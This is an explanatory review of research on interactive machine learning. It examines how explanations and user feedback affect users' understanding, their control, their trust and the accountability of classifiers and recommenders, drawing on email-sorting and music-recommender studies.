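# Explanations, user feedback and accountability in interactive machine learning

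## Background: interactive learning, explanations and accountability

In interactive machine learning, the people who use a model train or adjust it through repeated, quick input. Examples include a junk-mail filter that changes when someone moves a message out of the junk folder and a music service that adapts to likes and dislikes. Many such systems also explain their outputs, for example by marking the words that led to an email's label. An explanation lets users see why a system went wrong, and feedback gives them a way to correct it. Whether the two together make the system more accountable depends on what happens between a user noticing an error and the system changing, and on whether anyone has to answer for it if the system does not change.

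### The learning loop

In conventional applied machine learning, users have little direct contact with the model. Specialists collect the data, choose the features (the properties of the input that the model uses), select and tune an algorithm, and assess the result. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes one such project, in which specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The biochemists would look at a grouping and object that two proteins did not belong together, or that a cluster was too small. The specialists then adjusted their parameters, recomputed everything and brought a new version to the next meeting. Frustrated with this routine, the specialists eventually wrote algorithms that allowed many groupings to be tried in a single sitting.

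Interactive learning works in a short loop in which the system predicts, the user corrects, the model updates, and the next prediction shows the effect. Amershi and colleagues describe the updates as rapid, focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes the model much). Such updates allow someone with no training in machine learning to steer the model by trial and error. Real systems do not always fit this description. Renner (2020), in *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, mentions an early tool for sorting documents by theme that took 5 to 50 seconds per update.

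The term "interactive machine learning" goes back to Fails and Olsen, who used it in 2003 for a system called Crayons. Users painted over parts of an image to mark them as foreground or background, the system returned its own division of the whole image, and the users painted again wherever that division was wrong. Most of them reported that they were just looking for the misclassified parts. Crayons gave no explanations and arguably didn't need to, because users could see the error in the picture and correct it by painting over it. A wrong label on an email, by contrast, does not show which part of the message produced it.

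In interactive learning, the system also influences the user. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who, while training a program to recognise her gestures, discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Some students who built instruments with the same program changed their goals to suit what it could learn. This complicates evaluation, since a satisfied user may have adapted to the system as much as it adapted to them.

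### Explanations, mental models and feedback

In interactive machine learning, an explanation comes after the model's prediction and before the user's correction. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that without explanations, a person doing active learning, a common method in which the system chooses examples for a person to label, finds out neither what the model has learned nor what effect the labels had. Users who can watch the model's behaviour change are better off, but they still have to guess at its logic, so it is hard to predict which correction would help.

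Most of these explanations are local, meaning that they show why a model gave one particular output, for example by listing the words that counted most in labelling one email. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example with a chart of how a price estimate rises with the size of a house.

Either kind gives the user a mental model, a working idea of how the system reaches its outputs. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, treat the ability to predict the system's behaviour as the sign that a user has such a model. People form mental models whether or not the system provides explanations, and a wrong model misdirects their corrections. Someone who believes that an email program sorts by sender, when it sorts by vocabulary, will make corrections that teach the program something they didn't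 intend.

Corrections come in two main forms. With instance-level feedback, the user tells the system whether one output is right, or what the right label is. With feature-level feedback, the user tells it which parts of the input should count, and for which answer. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants messages from her colleague Bob to go to her sports folder when they mention hockey and to her project folder when they concern work. If she can only give labels, she files one of Bob's hockey messages under sports and hopes the program learns to sort by topic and not by sender. Learning this may take so many messages that the hockey season ends first. With feature-level feedback, she can tell the program directly that the word "hockey" indicates the sports folder.

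Some tasks have no right answer, so user feedback on them is not strictly a "correction". *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) distinguishes tasks with one correct answer, where feedback repairs an objective error, from subjective tasks, where feedback brings the system's model closer to the user's mental model. Success is harder to define in subjective tasks because accuracy on a fixed set of test answers does not capture it.

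### The naive Bayes text classifier

Many of the experiments on explanation and feedback use a naive Bayes classifier, an old and simple method for sorting text into categories. It suits this research because a short explanation can accurately describe what the classifier computes. Textbooks still teach the method, and *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) introduces it with everyday examples of classification such as sorting mail.

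Training consists mostly of counting. For each category, or class, the classifier estimates how probable each word is from example documents that already have labels:

P(word | class) = (occurrences of the word in the class + 1) / (all words in the class + number of distinct words in the training set)

The added 1 is there because a word that never occurred in a class would otherwise have probability zero, and a single zero would wipe out all the other evidence. The classifier also needs a prior, P(class), which is the share of training documents that belong to the class. To label a new document it multiplies the prior by the probability of every word in the document:

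score(class) = P(class) × P(word 1 | class) × P(word 2 | class) × …

The class with the highest score becomes the label, and dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives a percentage for each class. The method is "naive" because it treats every word as independent of its neighbours and its position.

Suppose that a baseball coach writes, "Our goal this spring is a better pitch from everyone on the team," and that the classifier's vocabulary contains only three of these words, with the probabilities below.

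| Word | In hockey mail | In baseball mail | Absolute difference | Ratio | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | .010 | .002 | .008 | 5.0 | hockey |
| pitch | .001 | .006 | .005 | 6.0 | baseball |
| team | .012 | .009 | .003 | 1.3 | hockey |

With equal priors, the hockey score is proportional to .010 × .012 × .001, or 0.00000012, and the baseball score to .002 × .009 × .006, or 0.000000108. The classifier therefore assigns hockey a probability of about 53% and mislabels the email.

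To explain each prediction, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, highlighted the three words in the email with the largest absolute difference between their two probabilities. In the coach's email, this rule ranks "goal" first and "pitch" second, ahead of "team". But "pitch" is evidence for baseball. The absolute value discards the sign, so a reader who sees "pitch" highlighted under the label "hockey" could reasonably conclude that the system counts it as evidence for hockey. Smith-Renner and colleagues acknowledge that their method can highlight words that are probable for the class not predicted.

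EluciDebug, a prototype email program built by Kulesza and colleagues, sizes each word in a word cloud by the ratio of its two probabilities and colours it by the class it favours. In the coach's email, "pitch" would be the largest word, in baseball's colour. The ratio also matches the classifier's arithmetic, which is multiplication, so 5 × 1.33 / 6 gives odds of about 1.11 to 1, or a probability of 53%. Differences between the probabilities can't be multiplied this way, and they give more weight to common words. A rare word with probabilities of .0010 and .0001 has a ratio of 10, which makes it far stronger evidence than "team", but its difference is only .0009.

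If the coach's assistant labels the same email "baseball", it joins the training examples, and the classifier treats all three words as somewhat more typical of baseball, including "goal". For feature-level feedback, Renner describes a simple rule that raises a word's probability by 20% for the class the user names and lowers it by 20% for the other. If the assistant names "pitch" as a baseball word, the word's probabilities become .0072 for baseball and .0008 for the other class, and the classifier changes its prediction to baseball, with a probability of about 57%.

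Naming "goal" as a baseball word would produce the same 57%, but it would weaken the best evidence for hockey in every later email. The error came from the word "goal", which the assistant can see means an aim in this sentence. The assistant has no way to record that in the classifier, because the classifier holds one probability per class for "goal" regardless of the sentence around it.

### Understanding and control

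The assistant's difficulty is an example of a general problem. From here on, understanding means being able to say why the system gave an output and to predict what it will do next. Control means being able to change the system's behaviour as intended, without unwanted changes elsewhere. Teso and colleagues connect the two, arguing that understanding helps people give appropriate feedback. Earlier work cited by Kulesza and colleagues supports this connection, having found a linear correlation between the quality of users' mental models and their ability to make a system do what they wanted. Even with such a correlation, many users could understand an error and still be unable to correct it.

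Renner gives the example of a tool that estimates house prices. A homeowner learns from the tool's explanation that her large lot has raised her estimate, but she knows that most of the lot is too steep to use. If the tool accepts no input, she understands the estimate but cannot control it. If she can adjust the importance of lot size and turns it down to zero, the updated model may still give it some weight, because ignoring it altogether would make the estimates much less accurate. The model may also give more importance to other features, so that prices change for reasons she never raised. Renner distinguishes two aspects of control: adherence, whether the model changes as the user asked, and stability, whether it otherwise stays the same.

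Users can also have control without understanding. A neighbour who types in the true sale prices of a dozen houses and sees the estimates improve has some control over the tool, despite knowing nothing about how it works. But feeling in control is not good evidence of having control. Renner cites a 2018 study by Vaccaro and colleagues as finding that, in opaque systems, controls whose effect users cannot easily check may raise satisfaction whether or not they work.

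A model need not obey every correction. Users make mistakes, and the homeowner benefits from a high estimate if she is selling and a low one if she is disputing her taxes. There can be good reasons to reject her correction, and whether anyone owes her an explanation of those reasons is a question of accountability.

### Accountability in political theory and in interface research

The most useful definition of accountability for this purpose comes from the study of government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted a way to establish whether European Union institutions are accountable, but found that people used the word for almost anything good about an organisation. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament,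 an auditor or a journalist. The forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

The last element, the possibility of consequences, is the contested one, since some scholars consider reporting and debate sufficient. Bovens insists on it because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. He defines consequences broadly, to include fines, disciplinary measures and damaging publicity. They need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot enforce a recommendation, but a parliament can press the responsible minister. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into the same steps of giving reasons, debate and consequences, and counts both rewards and penalties as consequences.

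Several things that people commonly call accountability fail this test. Transparency fails because information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it. Consultation and participation fail because they inform decisions before they are made and lack justification, judgement and consequences. Control is the closest to accountability, which Bovens regards as one form of it. He excludes orders and financial incentives, which direct conduct without requiring anyone to explain it.

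By this standard, an explanation on a screen is a form of transparency, and a feedback button is a form of participation or control. Highlighted words show which numbers were large, but they do not justify the decision to rely on those numbers. A classifier cannot have obligations or suffer a penalty, so the actor has to be a person or organisation behind the system, such as the company that built it or the bank that uses it to assess loans. Legal duties to explain can bind some of these actors.

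Interface researchers have used "accountability" in a narrower sense. Smith-Renner and colleagues, who ran two experiments with emails about hockey and baseball, started from the idea that explanations reveal flaws, that users want to fix the flaws they see, and that an explanation may therefore frustrate users who have no way to give feedback. The accountability in their title amounts to users being able to act on the flaws they are shown. This narrower sense has the advantages that designers can build for it, experimenters can test it, and users who can repair their own junk-mail filters have little need for a forum to hold someone else to account.

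When people other than the user are involved, a system can be accountable in one sense but not the other. A bank clerk may be able to correct a loan model while the applicant it turned down has nobody to question. Conversely, an auditor with the right powers could make the bank retrain the model even if no customer or clerk had ever given it feedback. An assessment of an interactive system therefore has to cover separately whether users can find out why the system erred, whether they can change it, and whether anyone must answer for it if it does not change. Experiments can largely settle whether users find the cause of an error and whether their corrections take effect. Whether anyone must answer depends on who operates the system and what that operator owes to the people who use it or are affected by its decisions.

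## Deciding whether to offer explanations, feedback or both

The designer of a classifier can show users only its output, or can also explain the output, let users give feedback on it, or do both. The most direct comparison of these options comes from the two email experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues. They concluded that explanations and feedback should be offered together, because explanations alone frustrated users of a poor model, while asking for detailed feedback without an explanation somewhat reduced users' trust in a good model. This advice may well be sound, but the experiments mainly measured how people felt about a system, and the finding about frustration is weaker than it sounds.

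### How the experiments worked

Smith-Renner and colleagues recruited 180 people for each experiment through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants imagined that they had to sort their boss's inbox and judged whether a program that labels emails "hockey" or "baseball" would be worth using. The program, a naive Bayes classifier, was trained on 16 emails in the first experiment and labelled 76.5% of a test set correctly (the "weak model" below). In the second, it was trained on 200 emails and labelled 94.4% correctly (the "strong model").

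Everyone reviewed 20 emails, of which the weak model mislabelled five and the strong model two. Participants were in six groups of about 30 people. Three groups saw three highlighted words in each email as an explanation, and the other three saw only the label. Within each set of three, one group could give no feedback, one gave instance-level feedback by confirming or correcting each label, and one gave feature-level feedback by naming the three most useful words in each email and the sport they indicated.

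The model did not learn during the session. The researchers reminded participants of this with every email and told them that the model would take in their feedback after the twentieth, but it never did so while they were taking part. The researchers wanted to separate the effect of being able to give feedback from the effect of how well a model uses it. Because no participant ever saw a correction succeed or fail, any benefit of feedback in the ratings comes from being asked for it and expecting it to count.

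Participants then rated statements on seven-point scales, such as that they would trust the model or feel frustrated using it. They also estimated how well the model would do on new emails, and predicted its labels for four emails, two of which they had already reviewed. The researchers' two main hypotheses about explanations were that explanations without feedback would increase frustration, and that explanations would make people expect the model to improve, since a person who can explain a mistake usually learns from it.

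### Frustration and trust

With the weak model, explanations made people more frustrated (F = 20.05, p < .001) and reduced their trust (F = 14.57) and willingness to use the model (F = 19.49). The F value compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, so a value around 1 or lower means no visible effect. Feedback reduced frustration (F = 7.92) and increased trust (F = 4.27) and willingness to use the model (F = 3.76), although only feature-level feedback differed reliably from no feedback on willingness to use.

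The shares below come from charts in the dissertation of Renner, the experiments' lead author. In a group of 30, one person accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences mean little.

| Share who agreed | Explanation | No feedback | Instance-level | Feature-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model: would be frustrated | None | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Weak model: would be frustrated | Three words | 73% | 62% | 48% |
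| Weak model: would trust it | None | 57% | 73% | 77% |
| Weak model: would trust it | Three words | 30% | 38% | 45% |
| Strong model: would be frustrated | None | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Strong model: would be frustrated | Three words | 23% | 27% | 10% |
| Strong model: would trust it | None | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Strong model: would trust it | Three words | 73% | 77% | 83% |

Participants also gave written reasons for their frustration ratings. Smith-Renner and colleagues report that 81% of those who had seen the weak model's explanations thought the model was not good enough, compared with 26% of the others. These figures don't fit with the 40% they give for all participants together, though the direction of the difference is clear. Participants who had seen explanations tended to complain about the model's choice of words, while the rest tended to complain about the number of mistakes.

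With the strong model, frustration was low, and neither explanations nor feedback changed it reliably. For trust, the effect of each depended on the other (interaction F = 5.69, p = .004). Among people who saw no explanations, 90% of those who gave no feedback trusted the model, but only 63% of those who had to name words did. Among people who saw explanations, trust was highest for those who named words. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between 90% and 63% was the only reliable one between any two groups. In their discussion, Smith-Renner and colleagues compare people who named words without seeing explanations (63%) with people who named words and saw them (83%), but their tests did not confirm that difference.

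They suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback without knowing why the model needs it or how best to help. Asking for three words on every email may also have made a good model look worse, because needing so much help made it seem unfinished. The experiment can't distinguish between these two interpretations.

Explanations of the strong model also made people feel that they understood it better, by a narrow margin (F = 3.92). Smith-Renner and colleagues report no such effect for the weak model. They measured this feeling by agreement with the statement "I understand how this model makes decisions", which is weak evidence of actual understanding.

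### Users' belief that models correct themselves

Sixty participants reviewed the weak model's labels but could not give it feedback. Afterwards, 47% expected it to do better on new emails. When they were shown an email that the model had previously mislabelled, 53% predicted that it would now get the label right. Of the participants who had given feedback, 82% predicted this, which is reasonable given what the researchers had told them.

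The 53% is weaker evidence of a misconception than it looks. There were only two possible labels, and the researchers did not show the model's predictions at this stage, so participants presumably had to remember which of the 20 emails it had got wrong. The model had been right three times out of four, so anyone who had forgotten would sensibly predict the right label. Also, even the participants without feedback entered the correct label for every email, as a check on whether they knew the answers. These entries went to the researchers and not to the model, but some participants may have assumed that the model would learn from them.

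The written comments are better evidence. Of the 60 participants without feedback, 17 expected the model to learn from its mistakes or expressed a similar misconception. Only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. One of them reasoned that a model using the same words as before would make the same number of errors. Of all participants, 19% described the strong model as learning by itself, and one wrote that "the machine gains consciousness".

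Explanations did not strengthen this belief in either experiment, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis (F = 1.28 for the weak model and 0.79 for the strong one). The weak model's explanations may have reduced it. Without feedback, 43% of the people who saw explanations predicted that the model would correct the repeated email, compared with 63% of those who saw none. But the difference was only six people, and with the strong model, ratings of expected improvement were higher with explanations (60%) than without (43%).

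Feature-level feedback did raise expectations. About 76% of the people who gave it expected the weak model to improve, and 90% expected the strong one to, although the strong model had far less room for improvement. People who gave instance-level feedback did not have significantly higher expectations than people who gave none. Some in the instance-level group wrote that they would have liked to tell the model why it was wrong.

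This belief matters for accountability because users who expect a system to notice its own errors have little reason to report them. It persists with newer systems. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils tried to spot an AI agent among human players. One pupil asked whether the agent improved between games, and another was surprised that it remembered things from the day before. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) describes a related mistake among users of AI companions. A companion's responses change because the conversation has given it more context, but users conclude that the system itself has changed and come to understand them. This second paper's argument is theoretical and the pupils' remarks are anecdotes, so neither shows how common the belief is.

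Users cannot easily tell from a system's behaviour whether it learns from them, remembers them or does neither. Smith-Renner and colleagues therefore recommend that designers tell users how the model handles feedback, or how accurate it could become. Where feedback is impossible, designers should make sure that users do not think they are giving it. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) similarly advises designers to set expectations about how and when feedback will improve the user's experience.

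### What the feedback did for accuracy

After the sessions, the researchers applied each participant's feedback to a copy of the model and measured its accuracy. For instance-level feedback, they added the participant's 20 labelled emails to the training set. For feature-level feedback, they applied the 20% rule to the words the participant had named.

| Model | Before feedback | After instance-level feedback | After feature-level feedback |
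|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Feedback in the form of labels removed about 30% of the weak model's errors and about 13% of the strong model's. Feedback in the form of words removed about 41% and 25%, respectively. The weak model improved more partly because 20 new emails more than doubled its training set but added only a tenth to the strong model's.

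In both experiments, accuracy after feedback differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between participants who had seen explanations and those who had not. This is the study's only result about actual control rather than feelings of control, and it goes against the idea that explanations lead to better corrections, which Teso and colleagues give as a main reason for combining explanations with feedback. Explanations did influence which words people chose, but this did not make their feedback more useful. With the weak model, 28% of the words named by people who saw explanations were among the model's top three, against 21% for people who did not. With the strong model, the shares were 52% and 40%.

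One likely reason is that participants already knew the subject. They labelled 91% of the weak model's emails correctly and only 1% incorrectly, and were unsure about the rest. Somebody who knows that "puck" is a hockey term can say so without seeing how the model uses the word. Explanations could matter more where users do not know which features are relevant, or where the model relies on something they would not think to mention. In the earlier EluciDebug study, users with explanations corrected the program better, but they could also give feature-level feedback, so the study cannot show which of the two helped.

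Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the model fixed the specific error a user complained about, which that user would care about. Smith-Renner and colleagues do not report whether the updated model correctly labelled a mislabelled email that a participant had named words to fix. A model can improve on 796 test emails and still get that email wrong.

### Whether explanation without feedback is the worst combination

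*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of ways for people to correct language-processing models, generalizes the frustration result. According to the survey, the most frustrating thing a designer can do is show explanations to people who cannot give feedback. The strong-model experiment does not support this. The most frustrated group there, at 27%, had explanations and could also correct labels, and none of the differences in frustration was reliable.

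For the weak model, the group with explanations and no feedback was indeed the most frustrated, at 73%. Two separate effects would explain this, since explanations and the lack of feedback each raised frustration and that group had both. The results do not fit the researchers' hypothesis that explanations frustrate people because they reveal flaws that people cannot fix. If that were so, explanations should raise frustration most where there is no feedback. They raised the share of frustrated people by 23 points in the groups without feedback, compared with 35 points in those that corrected labels and 25 points in those that named words.

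The formal test for such a connection is again the interaction, which was not significant for frustration (F = .06). The paper and the dissertation both print p = .094, which would be close to significant, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because an F of .06 in a study of this size corresponds to a p of about .94.

Smith-Renner and colleagues concede part of this. Their summary of the first experiment attributes the frustration mainly to the model's low quality and not, as they had expected, to being unable to give feedback. In one place they name feedback without explanations as the least frustrating combination, but in another they suggest that offering neither may frustrate people least. For the weak model, the ratings support feedback without explanations (23% to 27% frustrated). So a designer with a weak model who cared only about frustration would let users correct it and leave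 out the explanations.

That would be a poor way to decide, because the flaws that the explanations exposed were real. Averaged over the three feedback conditions, 69% of the people who saw only labels, without explanations, trusted the weak model, which mislabels almost one email in four, and 74% trusted the strong one, which mislabels about one in eighteen. Among people who saw explanations, the figures were 38% and 78%. This comparison runs across two separate experiments and the researchers did not test it, but the gap is large. It suggests that the explanations helped people tell the weak model from the strong one, and that the lower trust in the weak model was at least partly correct.

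Some of the distrust may still have been misplaced, because participants may have blamed the model for a fault in the highlighting method. The method highlighted words without regard to which sport they were evidence for. Smith-Renner and colleagues think this fault showed up more often with the weak model.

Their measurements of how accurate people thought the weak model was do not help settle this. They state in one place that feedback made participants think the model more accurate, and in another that feature-level feedback made participants think it less accurate than no feedback did. They report a statistical test only for the second statement (F = 4.72, p = .010).

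Neither experiment measured accountability in Bovens's sense, since nobody had to answer to the participants for the model's errors. The ratings also did not capture the narrower sense, in which users can act on the flaws they see. The improvement in trust and frustration came from a promise that the model would use the feedback later, so a company could presumably get the same improvement, at least for a while, from a feedback button that had no effect on the model.

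### The argument that explanations frustrate users who have no control

No direct replication of either experiment appears to have been published by late 2026. The closest studies use different tasks and mostly different methods, and they only partly support the argument about frustration.

*Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (2024) distinguishes two complaints about systems that recommend products or news. One is an asymmetry of information, because users are told little about why items are recommended. The other is an asymmetry of power, because users can seldom do anything except accept the recommendations. Explanations address only the first, and a user who learns exactly why the system misjudged her but still cannot change it may well feel worse than before.

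For *‘Transparency is Meant for Control’ and Vice Versa*, Storms, Alvarado and Monteiro-Krebs (2022) held workshops in which 11 Facebook users designed ways to make a news feed more transparent. Nearly all participants wanted to know why items appeared in a particular order. Many also felt that they should be able to intervene when the system drew wrong conclusions about them, and one said that information they could do nothing about would be frustrating.

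This is a prediction by a small group of volunteers about how people would feel, and Storms and colleagues note that Facebook's reputation may have influenced the volunteers' views. But the volunteers were thinking about a system that they actually use, with their own data in it, whereas people have little reason to want control over a system that handles a stranger's emails about hockey.

Studies in which users could actually change the system have not found that control reliably increases their trust in it. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) compared healthcare experts who adjusted a model's training data by hand with others who used an automated procedure. The manual group produced the better model, but trust rose slightly in both groups and did not differ significantly between them. The experts valued being able to configure the data, but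 too much control was also among their concerns. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* reports experiments in which correcting an object-detection system lowered users' trust in it.

Explanations also don't necessarily lead people to use the control they have. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed a chatbot's character with or without a display of what was happening inside the model. The display made no meaningful difference to how much they revised their designs. The two groups differed in how much they trusted the chatbot afterwards (p = .042), but not in how much their trust had changed since the start (p = .437).

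### The argument that control without understanding is risky

The opposing argument concerns what users may do to a system they do not understand. Barbosa and Barbosa make it most clearly in *You should not control what you do not understand*, a short position paper from a 2019 workshop, with no experiment. They accept that people dislike being left out of decisions and want the opportunity to intervene even when they don't mean to use it, but they worry that developers will hand out controls to keep users happy.

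People usually learn to use software by trying things, which is safe when they can undo an action and see what it did. Barbosa and Barbosa argue that machine learning models don't meet these conditions. The models' behaviour is too complex or unpredictable for people to learn much by trial and error, and users rarely know what data went into a model or what inputs it handles well. Users who experiment with the controls are therefore likely to make mistakes, with worse consequences when the model's task is more important. Barbosa and Barbosa conclude that users need some understanding of a model before they get control over it, especially if they will control the model itself rather than a single outcome.

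The second phase of the study by Storms and colleagues supports part of this argument. They used the workshop ideas to build a clickable mock-up of a personalised news service and tried it on 24 new participants, many of them young social science students. The mock-up had buttons that explained why an article appeared, sliders for the weight of different interests, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons. Most participants criticised the thumbs because they could not tell what a click would do. One woman, who disliked "trivial" political news but wanted to read about serious politics, could not tell whether a thumbs-down on a trivial story would get her less trivia or less politics. Another participant said of the sliders, "I really need to know how it works."

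Explanations did not always solve the problem. The workshop participants had asked to see the scores the system used to rank articles, but when the mock-up displayed such scores, the new participants could not understand them. Some people preferred to learn about the system through its controls. One woman found the sliders too complicated to adjust but wanted to see them because they would show what the algorithm had inferred about her.

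Controls can also create a false sense of understanding. One participant, who was looking at a mock-up, said she knew where the suggestions came from because she could configure everything herself. Participants were confident that they would notice if the system ignored their settings, but Storms and colleagues suspect that they overestimated this ability, especially for complicated controls such as sliders. The researchers also observed that people who felt in control were less interested in how the system worked. Offering control first could therefore leave users without real control and not curious enough to find that out.

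However, when Smith-Renner and colleagues measured accuracy, participants who had never seen an explanation improved both models as much as those who had. The results also varied little. After feature-level feedback, the weak model's accuracy was on average 9.7 points higher, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so hardly anyone can have made it worse. The strong model had less room to improve and slightly more room to get worse. If the results followed a normal distribution, about one in 25 of the people who named words and about one in 12 of those who gave labels made it slightly less accurate.

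This shows that control without explanation can be harmless in favourable conditions. The participants knew the right answers, wanted the same thing as the researchers and made small changes to a simple model. But feedback can also reduce a system's performance, as it did in earlier work cited by Smith-Renner and colleagues, including a 2007 study of news services that let readers edit their own profiles. And a change that does not harm average accuracy can still make the system worse on one kind of email, as when the coach's assistant makes "goal" a baseball word.

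### When a designer can offer only one

Supporters of both arguments would like users to get explanations and be able to give feedback. They disagree only about what to do when one is missing, which is common. Feedback takes time to give and effort to process, and a model shared by thousands of people cannot be changed to suit each of them.

Feedback without explanations is reasonable when users know the subject, can see the errors for themselves and can undo a bad correction. The painted images in Crayons met these conditions, and the sports emails mostly did too. Leaving out explanations is harder to defend when one person's correction changes other people's results or has effects where the user will not look.

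Even then, the designer cannot assume that people who want to be able to give feedback will do so. Participants in the two email experiments rated the importance of this ability at 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7, whatever condition they were in, but Smith-Renner and colleagues point out that these ratings do not measure how often they would use it. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of conversational agents, found that users rarely give high-quality feedback. Corrections often failed to bring the agent back to the task, and checking whether it had followed them was extra work. Under deadline pressure, some people copied the output without giving feedback.

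Explanations without feedback are easier to defend where no single user should be able to change the model, as with a bank's loan model. An applicant who sees that the model used the wrong income for her may well be frustrated. But the explanation gives her something specific to dispute, and if the bank has to answer her, an employee can correct the decision without giving her any control over the model.

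## Choosing an explanation that helps users find errors

A loan applicant can dispute a wrong income figure only if the explanation mentions income and the model relied on it. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) calls these requirements completeness and soundness. Completeness is how fully an explanation covers what drives the model, and soundness is how truthfully each part of the explanation describes the model.

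An explanation can be sound without being complete, and vice versa. The naive Bayes classifier gave the baseball coach's email a 53% probability of being about hockey. An explanation that lists only the word "goal" is sound, because that word did count towards hockey. But it leaves out "pitch", which counted towards baseball slightly more than "goal" counted towards hockey, so the reader doesn't learn how close the decision was. An explanation that the email "is about scoring goals" would be unsound, because the classifier only weighs single words. Someone who believed it might waste time labelling dozens of emails to teach the classifier the other meaning of "goal".

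A more complete explanation takes more of the user's attention. Even this small classifier holds two probabilities for every word in its vocabulary, and nobody would read them all to fix one email. Kulesza and colleagues draw on a theory that people will study a demanding explanation only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. They also cite Bunt and colleagues, who found that people had very little interest in any explanation of a system whose reasoning they could not directly control. Commercial services usually keep explanations short. At the time, the music service Pandora explained each recommendation in one sentence.

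### Early evidence from music recommenders

Two small studies of music recommenders provide the early evidence on how much users need to know. The earlier one, *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), gave 62 people an internet radio program called AuPair for five days. Users started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs or adding guidelines, such as a preference for garage rock. Everyone had a 15-minute introduction to the controls. A researcher spent another 15 minutes explaining to 30 of them how the program determines that two artists are similar and what it extracts from audio files.

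The people who had the extra lesson did better on questions about which action would produce a given result, both on the first day (p = .004) and on the fifth (p < .001). The other group's scores did not improve significantly over the five days of use, but their rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the 5.3 of the people who had taken the lesson.

The link to control is weaker. The group that had the lesson was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists, and participants' final scores did not predict satisfaction either. Only improvement over the five days seemed to matter. People whose scores rose most were more likely to say that adjusting the program had been worth the effort (p = .041), but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in that rating (R² = .07). The researchers report nine such tests, and none of the links with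 improvement would remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

Kulesza and colleagues relied on participants' ratings of whether the effort was worth it, because musical taste has no right answers to check against. These ratings don't measure how well participants controlled the recommender. The group's 2013 paper nevertheless describes the earlier study as showing that people with better mental models controlled the recommender better, and this is presumably the correlation that their later paper on EluciDebug cites. The data support a modest connection between learning about a system and feeling that one's adjustments are worthwhile.

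The 2013 study varied the explanations themselves. Seventeen people listened to up to eight songs that a recommender system had chosen for them, studied explanations on paper and told a researcher why they thought the system had chosen each song. The system found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees (branching sets of rules about features such as tempo and loudness) to choose songs by those artists.

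| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of each song | Other information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Four of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, a flow chart of the whole process | Three of the four best mental-model scores |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that approximated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | Four of the real trees | 5 similar listeners | Scores among the lowest |
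| Low | High | One feature, such as loudness | 15 similar listeners, certainty, the flow chart | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

The researchers had expected the medium mix to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. With four or five people in each group, the results are only a pattern to test further, but the interviews suggest reasons for it. The real trees took up so much attention that the people who had them expressed about twice as many doubts and questions as the others. The flow chart seems to have helped, because half of the people who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other explanation. The one-feature explanations looked wrong to some participants, one of whom could not understand why the system "keeps going back to" loudness.

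Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to make explanations as sound and complete as possible, but to reduce soundness rather than completeness if users will not give the explanations enough attention. This fallback is doubtful when users are supposed to correct the system, because an unsound explanation can lead them to the wrong cause of an error. The study could not detect this problem because it measured what people understood, not whether they could correct a recommendation.

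### Satisfaction as a test of quality

Later studies have larger samples and test more directly what people can do with an explanation. They also show why designers should not choose explanations by asking users which they like. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no usable information. The researchers recruited 189 US residents through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and divided them into three equal groups. Participants chose the age at which hypothetical people should start drawing their Social Security pension to receive the most money in total, given each person's lifespan, marital status and benefit amount. Few participants knew much about the subject.

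Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group got no explanation, and another got placebic explanations, for example that a person would get the most benefits in the long run by filing at 70. The third got what Shymanski and colleagues call actionable explanations, for example that the person will live long and should therefore file late to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more cases without help.

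In the test, the actionable group's choices were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebic group (p = .0025). The group with no explanations was off by 2.87 years, so the placebic explanations were no better than none. The difference between the actionable group and the group with no explanations was not significant (p = .073), but the actionable group earned significantly more in accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups.

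The two groups that received explanations were almost equally satisfied with the assistant that gave them (p = .843). The group given actionable explanations rated them as more helpful than the other group rated theirs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .091), so a larger study might find that users notice some difference. Participants could see their errors after each answer, and those who made smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful, whichever kind they had received.

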